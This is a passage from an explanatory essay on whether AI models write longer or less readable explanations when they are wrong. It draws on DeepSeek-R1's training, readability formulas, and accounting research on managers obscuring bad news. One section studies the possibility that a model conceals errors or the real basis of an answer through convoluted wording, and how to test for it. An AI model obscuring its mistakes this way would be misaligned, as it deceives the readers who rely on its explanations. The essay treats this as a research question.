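# Do AI models write longer or more convoluted explanations when their answers are wrong?

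## The question and the measures it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers. Some explanations are short and plain, while others run on for pages or obscure a simple point with technical wording. A reader may suspect that a long or convoluted explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. Researchers can test this by comparing the length and readability of what models write when they are right and when they are wrong.

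In an invented example, someone asks a model to multiply 17 by 24. One reply runs: "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the total is 408." Another runs: "A convenient approximation starts from the neighbouring product 17 × 25, which equals 425; since this approximation enlarges the second factor, a compensating adjustment becomes necessary, and subtracting 24 accordingly produces 401." The short reply is right, but the long one subtracts 24 when it should subtract 17, and that error takes some work to find. If wrong replies were generally long and convoluted like this one, people could catch errors by style without checking the arithmetic.

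Accounting researchers have asked a similar question about companies for decades. Their management obfuscation hypothesis holds that managers make reports harder to read when the news is bad, and Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, found that firms with lower earnings file longer reports that are harder to read. Obfuscation means making a text harder to understand in order to hide something, but researchers can measure only the style from the text, not the writer's purpose.

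### The reasoning trace and the explanation

Current models often write two texts when they answer a question. They write the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, while working towards an answer. The explanation is the justification they give the reader with the answer, and it may differ a good deal from the trace.

Models before 2024 mostly wrote out their steps when a user asked them to. Reasoning models do so by habit, and the habit comes from training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe: DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and then adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become likelier. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model made 16 attempts. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and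 another for placing the reasoning between two tags that mark where it starts and stops. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, then without the reward for tags, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, whatever that text contains. The scoring at this stage does not check whether the reasoning is true, readable or even relevant.

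The traces grew anyway, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the small chunks of text in which a model reads and writes). Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a later analysis of the same model family, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that a model is reconsidering what it has already written, and ties this behaviour to the stretch of training in which responses got longer. Some of the growth came late in training, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. A long trace is thus partly a product of how developers trained the model, and it can accompany right answers as easily as wrong ones.

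The first version of DeepSeek-R1 produced reasoning traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final version, DeepSeek added conversational training examples and a reward for keeping to one language, although that reward slightly reduced accuracy. It also trained the model on human preferences, but the helpfulness score covered only the final summary, so different rewards shaped the trace and the summary. A finding about the length of traces may therefore not hold for explanations, and a study has to make clear which of the two it measured.

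Reasoning traces are also hard to measure because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish them in raw form, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. After an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, the company released a trace summary that two human experts had rewritten with another model's help, so its word count would mostly reflect the rewriting. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026) scored the readability of 120 chatbot replies about wisdom-tooth complications and kept only the final visible text. Even a raw trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer.

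### Difficulty, uncertainty and concealment

Suppose someone collects a thousand replies and finds that the wrong ones are longer. That result could have at least three explanations, including the obvious one that models ramble when they are wrong.

One is that the questions were hard. A hard problem takes more steps, and it also produces more mistakes. Difficulty would then be a confounder, a third factor that drives both the style of the text and the errors, and length would go with error even if the model wrote in exactly the same way whether it was right or wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, shows how easily this could happen. On a Spanish reading-ease scale where higher means easier, the models' answers averaged 42.8 on simple questions, 40.5 on middling ones and 37.4 on complex ones. For nearly all the models, correctness was also lowest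 on the complex questions. Someone who pooled all the answers could find denser prose alongside more errors and learn mainly that some legal questions are complex. (The pattern isn't perfectly neat: the models did best on the middling questions, because many of the simple ones demanded an exact citation or a judge's name.)

Or the model may have been unsure and tried one approach after another without settling on any. The trace would fill up with hedging, meaning words that express doubt, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". Its length would then reflect something about this particular attempt as well as the question.

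Concealment is a much stronger claim. It means that the wording came out long or technical because that makes an error, or the real basis of an answer, harder to notice. A model that has no sign of its own mistake is not concealing it, so evidence that wrong answers are long is far from enough to show concealment.

Asking the same question several times helps separate these. Models generate text partly at random, so repeated attempts can follow different reasoning and reach different answers. When DeepSeek-AI took the most common answer from repeated attempts at each AIME problem, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting can only help if the attempts disagree, so the model must have solved some problems on some attempts and failed on others. Those problems are the useful ones because their right and wrong attempts answer the same question.

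If difficulty fully explains the gap in length between wrong and right answers, then wrong and right attempts at the same problem should be about equally long.

If uncertainty affects length, wrong attempts should still be longer than correct ones and contain more backtracking and hedging. Where a model's answers to a question vary widely, even its correct attempts should be long. But a remaining difference in length wouldn't prove that the model was uncertain. An early mistake can also lengthen an attempt, since the model then has to continue from a wrong number.

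If the model is instead concealing something, it need not be uncertain, so it may give the same answer every time. The convoluted wording should appear more in the explanation, which the reader sees, than in the trace, and it should depend on what the model has to hide. To test that, a researcher would have to keep the question the same, change what the model has reason to hide, and check whether the wording changes. Repeating the question alone would not show this.

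### Length and readability

Length is the easiest thing to measure. Studies of company reports count words, while studies of models usually count tokens. A short common word is typically one token and a long or rare word is several, and numbers and symbols take up tokens of their own. Models divide text differently, so 500 tokens from one may not be the same amount of text as 500 from another. Li takes the logarithm of the word count so that a few very long reports don't dominate the averages, and reasoning traces can need the same treatment.

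Readability formulas try to capture how hard a text is to read. The Fog index, which the American publisher Robert Gunning devised in 1952, is:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 15% long words scores 0.4 × (20 + 15) = 14, and one with 30 words per sentence and 20% long words scores 0.4 × (30 + 20) = 20. The score represents the years of schooling a reader needs to follow the text on first reading. On the scale Li gives, 14 is the border between "ideal" and "difficult", and 18 or above is unreadable.

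Flesch reading ease uses nearly the same ingredients but runs the other way, so that a higher score means an easier text:

Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On Flesch's reading ease formula, a text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 59.6, while one with 30 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores 32.6. Ehara (2026) explains in *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* that Flesch and others fitted the constants in their formulas to measures of how well people understood sample texts. Ehara also notes that such formulas remain the most widely used practical measures of difficulty.

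Readability formulas are crude, especially on the sort of text that models write. To apply one, a program needs rules for what counts as a word, a syllable and a sentence, and in equations, code and lists those rules are close to arbitrary. The right answer from the opening example has 16 words if it is split at the spaces, but 7 if the numbers and signs are left out. If the numbers are spelled out, "seventeen" has three syllables and counts as a hard word. Code is worse, because a whole function may contain no full stop and be counted as one sentence, while a decimal point may split a real sentence in two.

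A list's Fog index depends on how its sentences are counted. Ten bullet points of five words each, with no full stops, could count as one sentence of 50 words, which adds 20 to the index. If each bullet counts as its own sentence, the same list adds 2. *Assessment of the Readability of Web-Based Patient Education Material* reports that treating each bullet as a sentence lowered the estimated grade level of medical leaflets.

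Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*, scored ten health web pages with eight popular readability calculators. One page, on risk factors for diabetes, scored grade 7.0 on one calculator and 19.9 on another, though both supposedly applied the same formula. After the researchers removed incomplete sentences and stray full stops, the scores for that page under that formula ranged from 10.0 to 11.0, but for half of the pages this cleaning removed more than a fifth of the text. Li likewise deleted tables and headings before scoring annual reports, reasoning that the indices suit prose and not numbers. That is reasonable for a report of many thousand words, but equations may be most of the explanation in a worked solution to an algebra problem.

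Readability scores can be hard to interpret for ordinary prose too. In *AI in the Gray*, Ghafouri, Sastry and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's arguments on controversial topics had a higher Fog index than human arguments in every subject area, but they did not take this as a sign of deeper knowledge. ChatGPT tended to explain everything from the basics in long sentences, and the index counts even "interesting" as a complex word.

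Readability scores also only loosely match what people find hard. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with human judgments of 897 explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The Fog index had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the reading level judges assigned, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Word count alone did better, at 0.46, and the best of the measures that use a language model reached 0.53. On a set of excerpts from books and Wikipedia, however, word count was nearly useless. Length and apparent difficulty can therefore be hard to separate in a model's explanations, and a study that reports one should check the other.

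Those explanations averaged 144 words in about seven sentences, so missing a single full stop raises the average sentence length from about 21 words to 24 and the Fog index by 1.4. In *ELI-Why* (2025), the study that produced the explanations, fewer than 1% of one model's outputs got stuck repeating a phrase, yet these changed the variance of some readability scores by up to 50%. A small difference in average Fog between right and wrong answers could easily come from formatting.

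### How well a signal picks out errors

A difference in average length doesn't show how well length can warn a reader that an answer is wrong. Many studies measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a signal such as length ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

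If three wrong answers have 900, 500 and 300 tokens and three right ones have 600, 200 and 100, there are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The 900-token answer is longer than all three right answers, and the 500-token and 300-token answers are each longer than two. The wrong answer is longer in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The AUROC depends only on the order of the lengths, so taking their logarithms would not change it.

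The share of long answers that are wrong depends on the cut-off chosen for flagging them and on how common errors are, so an AUROC of 0.78 does not mean that 78% of long answers are wrong. Flagging every answer above 400 tokens here catches two of the three wrong answers and one of the three right ones. If the same rates held for 120 answers of which 12 were wrong, the rule would flag 8 wrong answers and 36 right ones, so more than four in five flags would be false alarms.

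The AUROC can also hide a confounder completely. Suppose that the answers of 900, 600, 500 and 300 tokens all came from one hard question, which the model got right only once, and that the two shortest came from an easy question, which it got right both times. Six of the seven pairs in which the wrong answer is longer then consist of a wrong answer to the hard question and a right answer to the easy one. A reader who wants to know which replies to double-check might still find length useful, because the longer answers come from the hard question. Within that question, though, the wrong answer is longer in only one of three pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.33, so the longer answer is more likely to be right.

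## Company reports: worse results, harder reading

### Why hard writing might pay

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish their results every year, so managers can't leave out bad ones. Managers can make bad results harder to find, but whether this has any effect depends on how share prices respond to public information.

According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices fully reflect all public information, so it makes no difference whether a fact appears in the first line of a report or deep in a footnote. Bloomfield (2002), in *The "incomplete revelation hypothesis" and financial reporting*, proposed the weaker claim that the harder it is to extract information from public data, the less completely prices reflect it. This can happen even when investors are rational, as they are in the economic models from which Bloomfield derived the claim.

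Suppose a company's profit looks healthy, but a fifth of it is a one-time gain from selling a building. An investor who notices this can gain, say, $1,000 by selling the shares before the price falls. If a clear report lets an analyst find the building sale with $100 worth of work, many analysts will look, and their selling will push the price down towards what the shares are worth. If the company scatters the details over several convoluted notes, and piecing them together takes $1,500 worth of work, fewer people will look and the price will stay too high for longer. Other investors can't simply infer the missing fact from the price, because prices also move when people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing money for a house.

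A manager who wants a high share price therefore gains by making bad news hard to extract, and Bloomfield argued that this motive partly explains many managers' decisions. This is the reasoning behind the management obfuscation hypothesis.

### Small studies, mixed results

Accounting researchers were comparing readability with profit well before 2002, with conflicting results. In 1986 John Courtis found no strong correlation between the two. In 1993 Subramanian, Insley and Blackwell concluded that profitable corporations had more readable narratives than unprofitable ones, according to Jones's summary in *A Comment to Contextualize "Performance and Readability"* (1994). Courtis then scored 32 passages from Hong Kong companies in *Readability of annual reports* (1995) and again found no link with profitability. A published comment on that paper nevertheless described the results as suggestive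 of a link but not conclusive.

Courtis (1998), in *Annual report readability variability*, instead measured how much readability varied within a text, because a manager who wants to hide something might write most of the text plainly and make only the awkward part difficult. For the chairman's address in each of 120 Hong Kong annual reports for 1994/5, Courtis took the Flesch reading ease scores of three 100-word passages and divided their standard deviation by their mean. Scores of 20, 30 and 40, for example, have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, which gives 33%. The actual values ranged from about 5% to 90%, and 106 of the 120 companies were above 10%.

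Courtis expected high variability and low readability to go with bad news and with heavy press coverage, and accepted the obfuscation hypothesis for companies with heavy coverage. This does not show that poor results produce murky prose, since journalists also write a lot about successful companies. Three short passages also give an unreliable measure of variation. Courtis later defined obfuscation as low reading ease combined with high variability, in *Corporate report obfuscation* (2004). This definition makes obfuscation measurable but leaves out the writer's purpose.

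The samples were mostly small. Li went through a 1994 review of 32 readability studies, 26 of them on annual reports, and found that only two had samples larger than 100, and those only slightly.

### Li's 55,719 annual reports

Li's own sample was several hundred times larger. It covers 55,719 firm-years (one company's report for one year) in the September 2006 draft of the study, which the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* published in 2008. The reports all date from 1994 to 2004 and are 10-K filings, the detailed annual reports that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

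A program removed tables, headings and any paragraph in which more than half of the characters were not letters. Li then dropped reports with fewer than 3,000 words or 100 lines left, and firms whose operating profit or loss exceeded the book value of their assets. The program computed the Fog index and the logarithm of the word count for each remaining report. Li checked the program by counting words and syllables by hand in passages from ten reports, and the hand counts mostly differed from the program's by less than 5%.

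Annual reports were hard to read in both good years and bad. Their average Fog index was 19.4, above the threshold of 18 for unreadable text, while a month of *Wall Street Journal* editorials averaged 15.2. The median report had 23,122 words.

Some firms have more to describe than others, whether or not they are doing well. Li therefore controlled for the firm's size, age and growth prospects, how much its share price and earnings fluctuate, how many lines of business and regions it operates in, and how many items its accounts contain. Li also controlled for large one-off gains or losses, recent takeovers and share issues, incorporation in Delaware, the industry and the year. Together, these controls explained only 8% of the variation in the Fog index and 18% in length.

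With the controls in place, Li estimated how readability changes with earnings, measured as operating profit divided by assets. A negative coefficient means reports get easier or shorter as earnings rise. Li also ran the analysis separately on the management discussion and analysis (MD&A), where managers describe past performance and the outlook in their own words, and on the notes, which set out the assumptions behind the accounts.

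| Text | Effect of earnings on Fog index | Effect of earnings on log word count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole report | −0.458 | −0.508 |
| MD&A | −1.659 | −0.284 |
| Notes | −0.185 | −0.551 |

All six coefficients are statistically significant, so firms with lower earnings wrote longer reports with higher Fog scores. The Fog effect is strongest in the MD&A, where managers have the most freedom over wording, as one would expect if they were obfuscating. But the MD&A is also where managers have to explain a bad year, which could make it harder to read even if they weren't obfuscating.

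The pattern also appeared when Li compared each firm with itself a year earlier. The change in the Fog index was 0.094 points lower for firms whose earnings rose than for firms whose earnings fell. A permanently complicated business wouldn't explain this difference, because it would be complicated in both years.

But the effects are very small. A rise in earnings from the 25th percentile (zero) to the 75th (11% of assets) lowers the Fog index by 0.05, equivalent to one word fewer in every eight sentences. Adding earnings to the controls left the share of variation explained at 8%. Reports from loss-making firms scored 0.16 points higher than those from profitable ones, compared with a standard deviation of 1.44 across all reports. Li called the effect of current earnings statistically significant but economically small.

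The difference in length seems substantial. The gap between loss-making and profitable firms is 0.184 on the logarithmic scale, so a loss-making firm's report is about 20% longer than that of a comparable profitable firm, or more than 4,600 extra words on a report of median length. The extra words may contain extra information, and Li notes that length is more likely than the Fog index to reflect how much a company discloses.

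The small gap in Fog probably explains much of the earlier confusion. A study would need about 1,200 reports from loss-making firms and 1,200 from profitable ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 when the standard deviation is 1.44. A study with 25 of each would detect it about 7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate that researchers normally accept. The gap in the MD&A is larger, at 0.625 points, but detecting it would still take roughly 260 reports from each group.

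### Profits that do not last

Li had good reason to expect only a weak link between a company's current earnings and how hard its annual report is to read. Investors can see a loss in the accounts without reading the prose, so a manager gains little by describing it confusingly. It would make more sense to obscure what the accounts don't show, such as whether this year's profit will recur next year.

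Li therefore tested whether readability is related to how persistent earnings are. In simplified form, the regression is:

next year's earnings = a + b × earnings + c × Fog + d × (earnings × Fog) + controls

Persistence is the amount by which next year's earnings rise for each extra unit of earnings this year. Here it equals b + d × Fog, so a negative d means that profits in foggier reports are less likely to last. For profitable firms, d was −0.028 one year ahead and −0.041 two years ahead. Moving from the 25th percentile of the Fog index (18.44) to the 75th (20.16) therefore lowers persistence by about 0.05 one year ahead and 0.07 two years ahead. For example, if 80 cents of each extra dollar of profit carried over to the next year for a firm at the 25th percentile, about 75 cents would carry over for a firm at the 75th.

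An effect of 0.05 is about as large as that of accruals, the part of reported profit not yet received as cash, which accountants have long treated as a warning sign. Longer reports went with a similar drop. The result also held when Li kept only firms with at least ten years of data and gave each its own baseline, so fixed differences between companies don't easily explain it.

Losses did not fit the hypothesis. A manager should want to hide a lasting loss even more than a fleeting profit, so losses in foggy reports should be more persistent, but Li found no such relation. The only significant result for length, two years ahead, was the opposite of the prediction, with losses in longer reports slightly less persistent. These tests included far fewer loss-making firms than profitable ones (about 7,000 firm-years against 23,000), but the estimates for Fog were also small, so a lack of data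 does not fully explain the result.

Share prices are a bigger problem. If hard-to-read reports keep bad news out of the price, the shares of firms that publish them should do worse later, once the news comes out. Li looked at returns over the next 12, 24, 36 and 48 months and found no significant association with readability or length. There was none even among small firms and firms with few institutional investors, whose shareholders should be the easiest to confuse. Li suggested that the test may lack the power to detect a small effect, but admitted that the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle". In the University of Michigan's *Firms with hard-to-read annual reports have lower earnings*, Li concluded that small investors may not suffer from unreadable reports, because the market seems to take readability into account.

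Unclear writing may even backfire. The American Accounting Association (2017) described research by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp in which investors judged poor results more negatively when the report was hard to read. The researchers suggest that these investors probably discount the manager's reassurances or rely more on outside sources. Under Bloomfield's argument, managers have a reason to obscure poor results only if doing so works, though they might still do it because they wrongly believe it works.

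### When bad news takes more explaining

These findings don't establish why struggling firms' reports are harder to read. In *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, Bloomfield (2008) considered several explanations for Li's results and examined three years of one company's filings to see what affects length and readability. According to the summary in Goncalves, Gaio and Ramos (2022), one possible explanation was obfuscation, and another was that bad news is inherently harder to communicate, which accounting researchers call the ontological explanation.

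Worse results quite plausibly take more explaining. A company that sold more shoes at the usual margin can say so in a sentence. One that lost money because it closed two factories, wrote down the value of an acquisition and is disputing the bill with its insurer needs several paragraphs, even if its manager is honest. In Li's data, firms with large one-off charges or volatile earnings had less readable MD&As and longer reports, as one would expect if unusual events take more explaining. Li controlled for these factors, but no set of accounting variables captures everything that makes a year complicated.

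Li acknowledged this problem and tried to get around it by looking for managers with a stronger motive to hide bad news. Executives with many unexercised stock options have such a motive, because the options are worth more when the share price is high. The link between a high Fog index and short-lived profits was stronger in firms where executives held more of these options. The result for length pointed the same way but was statistically weaker. This is better evidence than the averages that the writing is deliberately obscure, since it isn't obvious why bad news would be harder to describe at a firm whose executives hold more options. But firms don't grant options at random, and those that pay heavily in options may differ in other ways.

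Li also counted types of words in the MD&A, drawing on psychological research into how liars talk. Profitable firms that used more causation words, such as "because", had less persistent earnings, and so did those that wrote more about the future. Li suggested that people may explain more when they are covering something up, but they also explain more when there is more to explain. In the psychological research, liars used fewer first-person words such as "I" and fewer words such as "but" and "except", but Li found the opposite: firms with low earnings used more of both. The earlier research studied individuals outside business, while executives and lawyers write an annual report together, so these cues may not apply to annual reports.

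### Good news with something to hide

A better test needs a case in which the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. *Earnings management and annual report readability* (Lo, Ramos and Rogo, 2017) studies such a case, in firms that had probably managed their earnings, meaning that they used the leeway in accounting rules to raise reported profit. For example, a company that made $1.00 per share last year and is heading for $0.98 this year might report $1.01 by lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay.

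That company appears to have good news, because its earnings went up. Its report should therefore read easily if only bad news is hard to explain, but not if managers write obscurely when they have something to hide. Lo and colleagues predicted that it would be hard to read, and they found that the firms most likely to have managed earnings to beat the previous year's figure had MD&As with a higher Fog index. Li had earlier remarked that managers who had manipulated their way to good earnings might not want a clearer report.

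*The Fog index in accounting research* (Efretuei and Hussainey, 2023), a review of 126 articles, describes the reasoning behind the prediction. Managers who have adjusted the figures may complicate the text so that investors analyse it less deeply and miss the adjustment. Deceptive communication also tends to be linguistically more complex, which is a slightly different mechanism because someone defending a misleading figure may write tangled sentences without intending to confuse anybody.

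Some of the firms that Lo and colleagues identified as probably having managed their earnings may have beaten last year's figure honestly. If those firms wrote normally, including them would shrink the difference in readability, so this error wouldn't explain the result. It would be more worrying if companies with complicated businesses had both more room to adjust their profits and more difficult things to write about. Still, the study rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that reports are hard to read just because the headline result is bad.

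In an experiment with experienced managers, Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018, *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*) found that bad news was less readable than good news only when managers had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. Those managers created the difference mainly by writing more clearly about good news, and much less by obscuring bad news, which undercuts the usual picture of obfuscation. Li's averages can't distinguish these explanations, because either would produce a gap.

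Companies with very good news can also write complex reports. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted firms' quarters from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by how the share price moved in the three days around the earnings announcement. Reports were more complex in the best and worst groups than in the middle ones, on the Fog index and three other measures. They explain this with a model in which managers with excellent news add technical detail because expert investors can use it, managers with terrible news add detail that is no use to anyone, and those in between keep things simple. A straight-line regression like Li's can't detect this U-shape, and an investor who treated every complex report as a bad sign would undervalue some of the firms with the best news.

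## Company language: separating concealment from complex subject matter

Two company reports might both score 20 on the Fog index, one because a manager explains a new manufacturing process in technical detail and the other because a manager obscures the loss of the largest customer with qualifications. Investors who work through the first report learn more than they could from a plainer one, but those who read the second learn less. If researchers use only the Fog index, they can't distinguish the two reports, so their result averages opposite effects.

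Efretuei and Hussainey concluded in their review that the main difficulty with using the Fog index in accounting is separating concealment from complex subject matter. The articles they reviewed differ on whether complex language hides information, and the answer seems to depend on the subject. Merkley found in 2014 that managers adjusted what they wrote about research and development to give investors relevant information, but also found signs of obfuscation where they wrote about earnings. Laksmana and colleagues found in 2012 that companies with highly paid chief executives explained that pay less readably.

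To separate the two, a researcher has to estimate how complex a manager's language would have been if the manager had nothing to hide.

### Analysts' questions as a yardstick

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) based their estimate in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* on earnings calls. Many listed companies hold these calls every quarter, and managers present the latest results before taking questions from analysts who forecast earnings. The analysts are discussing the same company on the same day but have little reason to obscure anything. If both sides speak in long sentences full of long words, the subject probably calls for it, whereas it looks more suspicious if only the managers do.

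The researchers used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Arnold (2018), in a summary for the CFA Institute. They calculated separate Fog scores for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' language. They then estimated this regression, once for the presentations and once for the answers:

managers' Fog = β₀ + β₁ × analysts' Fog + (β₂ × business variable 1 + β₃ × business variable 2 + …) + residual

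The business variables are twelve facts that might make a company harder to talk about, such as its size, its debts, its spending on research, recent acquisitions and restructuring charges. The regression's predicted score is the information part of the managers' Fog. The residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, is the obfuscation part.

Suppose, with invented numbers for one call, that the regression for answers has an intercept (β₀) of 9 and a slope on analysts' Fog (β₁) of 0.34, and that the business variables add 0.6 for this company. The analysts' questions score 10, so the predicted score for the managers' answers is 9 + 0.34 × 10 + 0.6 = 13. The answers actually score 15, so the information part is 13 and the obfuscation part is 2. If the analysts' questions had scored 16, the predicted score would have been 15.04, and the same answers would have had an obfuscation part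 of −0.04.

The slope of 0.34 is realistic. Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, applied the method to later calls, and an earlier draft of their paper gives estimates from 71,648 calls between 2006 and 2016. An extra point of Fog in the analysts' language went with 0.34 points more in the managers' answers. It went with only 0.09 points more in the presentations, which managers prepare before they hear any questions. (The draft describes all its variables as ranks, but the predicted scores vary too widely for that to be true of analysts' Fog, so these are probably ordinary Fog points.)

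Bushee and colleagues then checked that the two parts differ. They reasoned that informative language should narrow the gap between what well-informed and poorly informed investors know, and that obfuscation should widen it. Nobody can observe that gap directly, so they used Yakov Amihud's measure of illiquidity, which divides the size of a share's daily price move by the value of the shares traded. A share that moves 1% on $10 million of trading is less liquid than one that moves 1% on $100 million. Investors who suspect that others know more are reluctant to trade, so each trade tends to move the price further.

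Bushee and colleagues found that the gap, which they call information asymmetry, was lower after calls with a larger information part and higher after calls with a larger obfuscation part. According to Arnold, the obfuscation part, at median values, was associated with a fall in liquidity of up to 12%. When companies were doing badly, their complex language was partly obfuscation and partly informative.

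The opposite signs are good evidence that the two parts of the Fog score really differ, because an arbitrary split should have given both parts roughly the same relationship with illiquidity. But a manager who rambles without trying to hide anything would also confuse listeners and produce a positive residual, so the test can show that some complex language leaves outsiders worse informed, but not that the manager intended this.

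### What the leftover part can wrongly absorb

In the draft, the regression's predictors account for only 20.5% of the variation in the Fog of managers' answers and 7.3% of the variation in their presentations. The remaining variation counts as "obfuscation". It is hard to believe that attempts to conceal things cause so much of the difference between calls.

Some of the complexity must come from habits of speech, because some managers talk in long sentences whatever the results are. Bushee and Huang deal with this in their later tests by comparing each company with itself, though that doesn't help when a company changes its chief executive. Some could come from language barriers. *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls* (Brochet, Naranjo and Yu, 2012) links these barriers to more complex language on the calls of companies outside the US. Some is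 probably noise from the transcripts, because whoever transcribes a call has to decide where the sentences end.

The most serious problem is complexity that the analysts don't know about. Suppose a manager has learned that a supplier is close to bankruptcy and honestly explains the complicated consequences. The analysts came to ask about sales, so their questions are simple. The explanation would raise the manager's Fog score but not the score predicted from the analysts' language, so the method would count an unusually candid answer as obfuscation.

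The method can also make the opposite mistake and count obfuscation as information. If a manager gives a convoluted answer and the analysts respond with convoluted follow-up questions, the benchmark rises and the obfuscation part shrinks. Bushee and Huang assume that managers influence the questions. They interpret a high information part as a sign that the manager was willing to engage with analysts and so encouraged them to keep asking complex questions. That is plausible, but it means the analysts' language is not an independent measure of how complex the subject is.

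The residuals also average zero by construction. If every manager in the sample added two points of needless Fog, the intercept would rise by two and the method would count the whole increase as part of the information component. The method can identify calls with more unexplained complexity than usual, but it can't estimate how common obfuscation is. A version for language models that compared a model's explanation with other explanations of the same question would have the same limitation.

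### Is the Fog index measuring the right thing?

All of this assumes that the Fog index measures complexity reasonably well. In *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald argued that it does so poorly for financial documents. The index counts even words that every investor knows, such as "company" and "management", as complex. "The company paid its employees" has five words, two of which count as complex, so it scores 0.4 × (5 + 40) = 18, which is unreadable on the scale Li used. Sentence length, the other half of the index, is hard to measure in annual reports because they are full of lists, headings and abbreviations.

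Loughran and McDonald proposed using the report's file size instead. They define readability as how well a document conveys the information investors need to value a company, and they found that file size is a better proxy for it than the Fog index. Measuring file size also requires no decisions about what counts as a word or a sentence, so other researchers can easily repeat the measurement.

Bonsall and colleagues objected in 2017 that file size reflects properties unrelated to the writing, since a company could double it by adding a few pictures. They proposed the Bog index, which comes from a commercial program for editing prose and scores words by familiarity instead of syllable count. Efretuei and Hussainey found only three accounting studies that used it.

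File size has another weakness as a measure of concealment. A large file may come from a company that discloses a lot or from one that pads its report, and Li's word counts were hard to interpret for the same reason. Loughran and McDonald have since moved away from readability. In *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), they question what readability scores measure and suggest that researchers try to measure complexity more broadly. That seems sensible for judging how hard a company is to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a complicated business from a manager who is hiding something.

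### Counting the numbers

Fog scores also depend on the numbers in a text, which most studies delete before their analysis. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, argued that numbers affect the words around them. A sentence that reports a 12% rise in sales is likely to be more concrete and plainly worded than one about "strategic repositioning", which has no number to report.

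They first tested this on newspaper articles, whose writers have no company results to defend. In 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1992 about the economy, trade and monetary policy, sentences with numbers were slightly longer than sentences without them, but scored almost 4 points lower on the Fog index because they contained fewer long words. In 923 articles about company earnings, the gap was nearly 8 points (14.8 with numbers, 22.7 without). Part of this gap would come from the formula itself if the program counted each figure as a short word, but the sentences with numbers also contained fewer long words in absolute terms.

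Company reports show the same pattern. Across 77,144 annual reports from 1994 to 2017, the correlation between the Fog index of the MD&A and the ratio of numbers to words was −0.45. Li found that less profitable firms write foggier reports, but this might be because profitable firms include more numbers. Siano and Wysocki therefore repeated Li's regression with and without controlling for this ratio. They did the same with the Bog index, and with a separate collection of quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993.

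| Reports and measure | Effect of profit, numbers ignored | Effect of profit, numbers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports, Fog index | −0.77 | −0.49 |
| Annual reports, Bog index | −3.81 | −3.00 |
| Quarterly reports, Fog index | −1.97 | 0.52 (not significant) |

Siano and Wysocki conclude that the prevalence of numbers largely explains the link between profit and readability. This is true of the quarterly reports, where the link disappears after controlling for numbers. In the annual reports, which are the kind Li studied, the same control removes only about a third of the effect on the Fog index and a fifth of the effect on the Bog index, and the remaining effects are still highly significant. The coefficient falls to −0.11 in another version of the Fog regression, but that version also compares each company only with itself, so the drop can't be attributed to the numbers alone.

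It is also unclear whether researchers should control for numbers. If a manager with poor results leaves out the figures and writes vaguely about "challenging conditions", the missing numbers are part of the concealment, and holding them constant would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. Siano and Wysocki acknowledge that managers' aims could drive both the numbers and the wording. The newspaper articles suggest that the link between numbers and simple wording doesn't depend on such aims, but they don't explain why less profitable companies include fewer numbers.

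### Whether listeners can tell the difference

If analysts and investors can distinguish informative complexity from obfuscation, managers have much less to gain from obfuscating. Bushee and Huang tested this by splitting managers' Fog into those two parts and examining what happened after each call. The draft gives results for 29,664 calls at companies with forecasts from at least three analysts.

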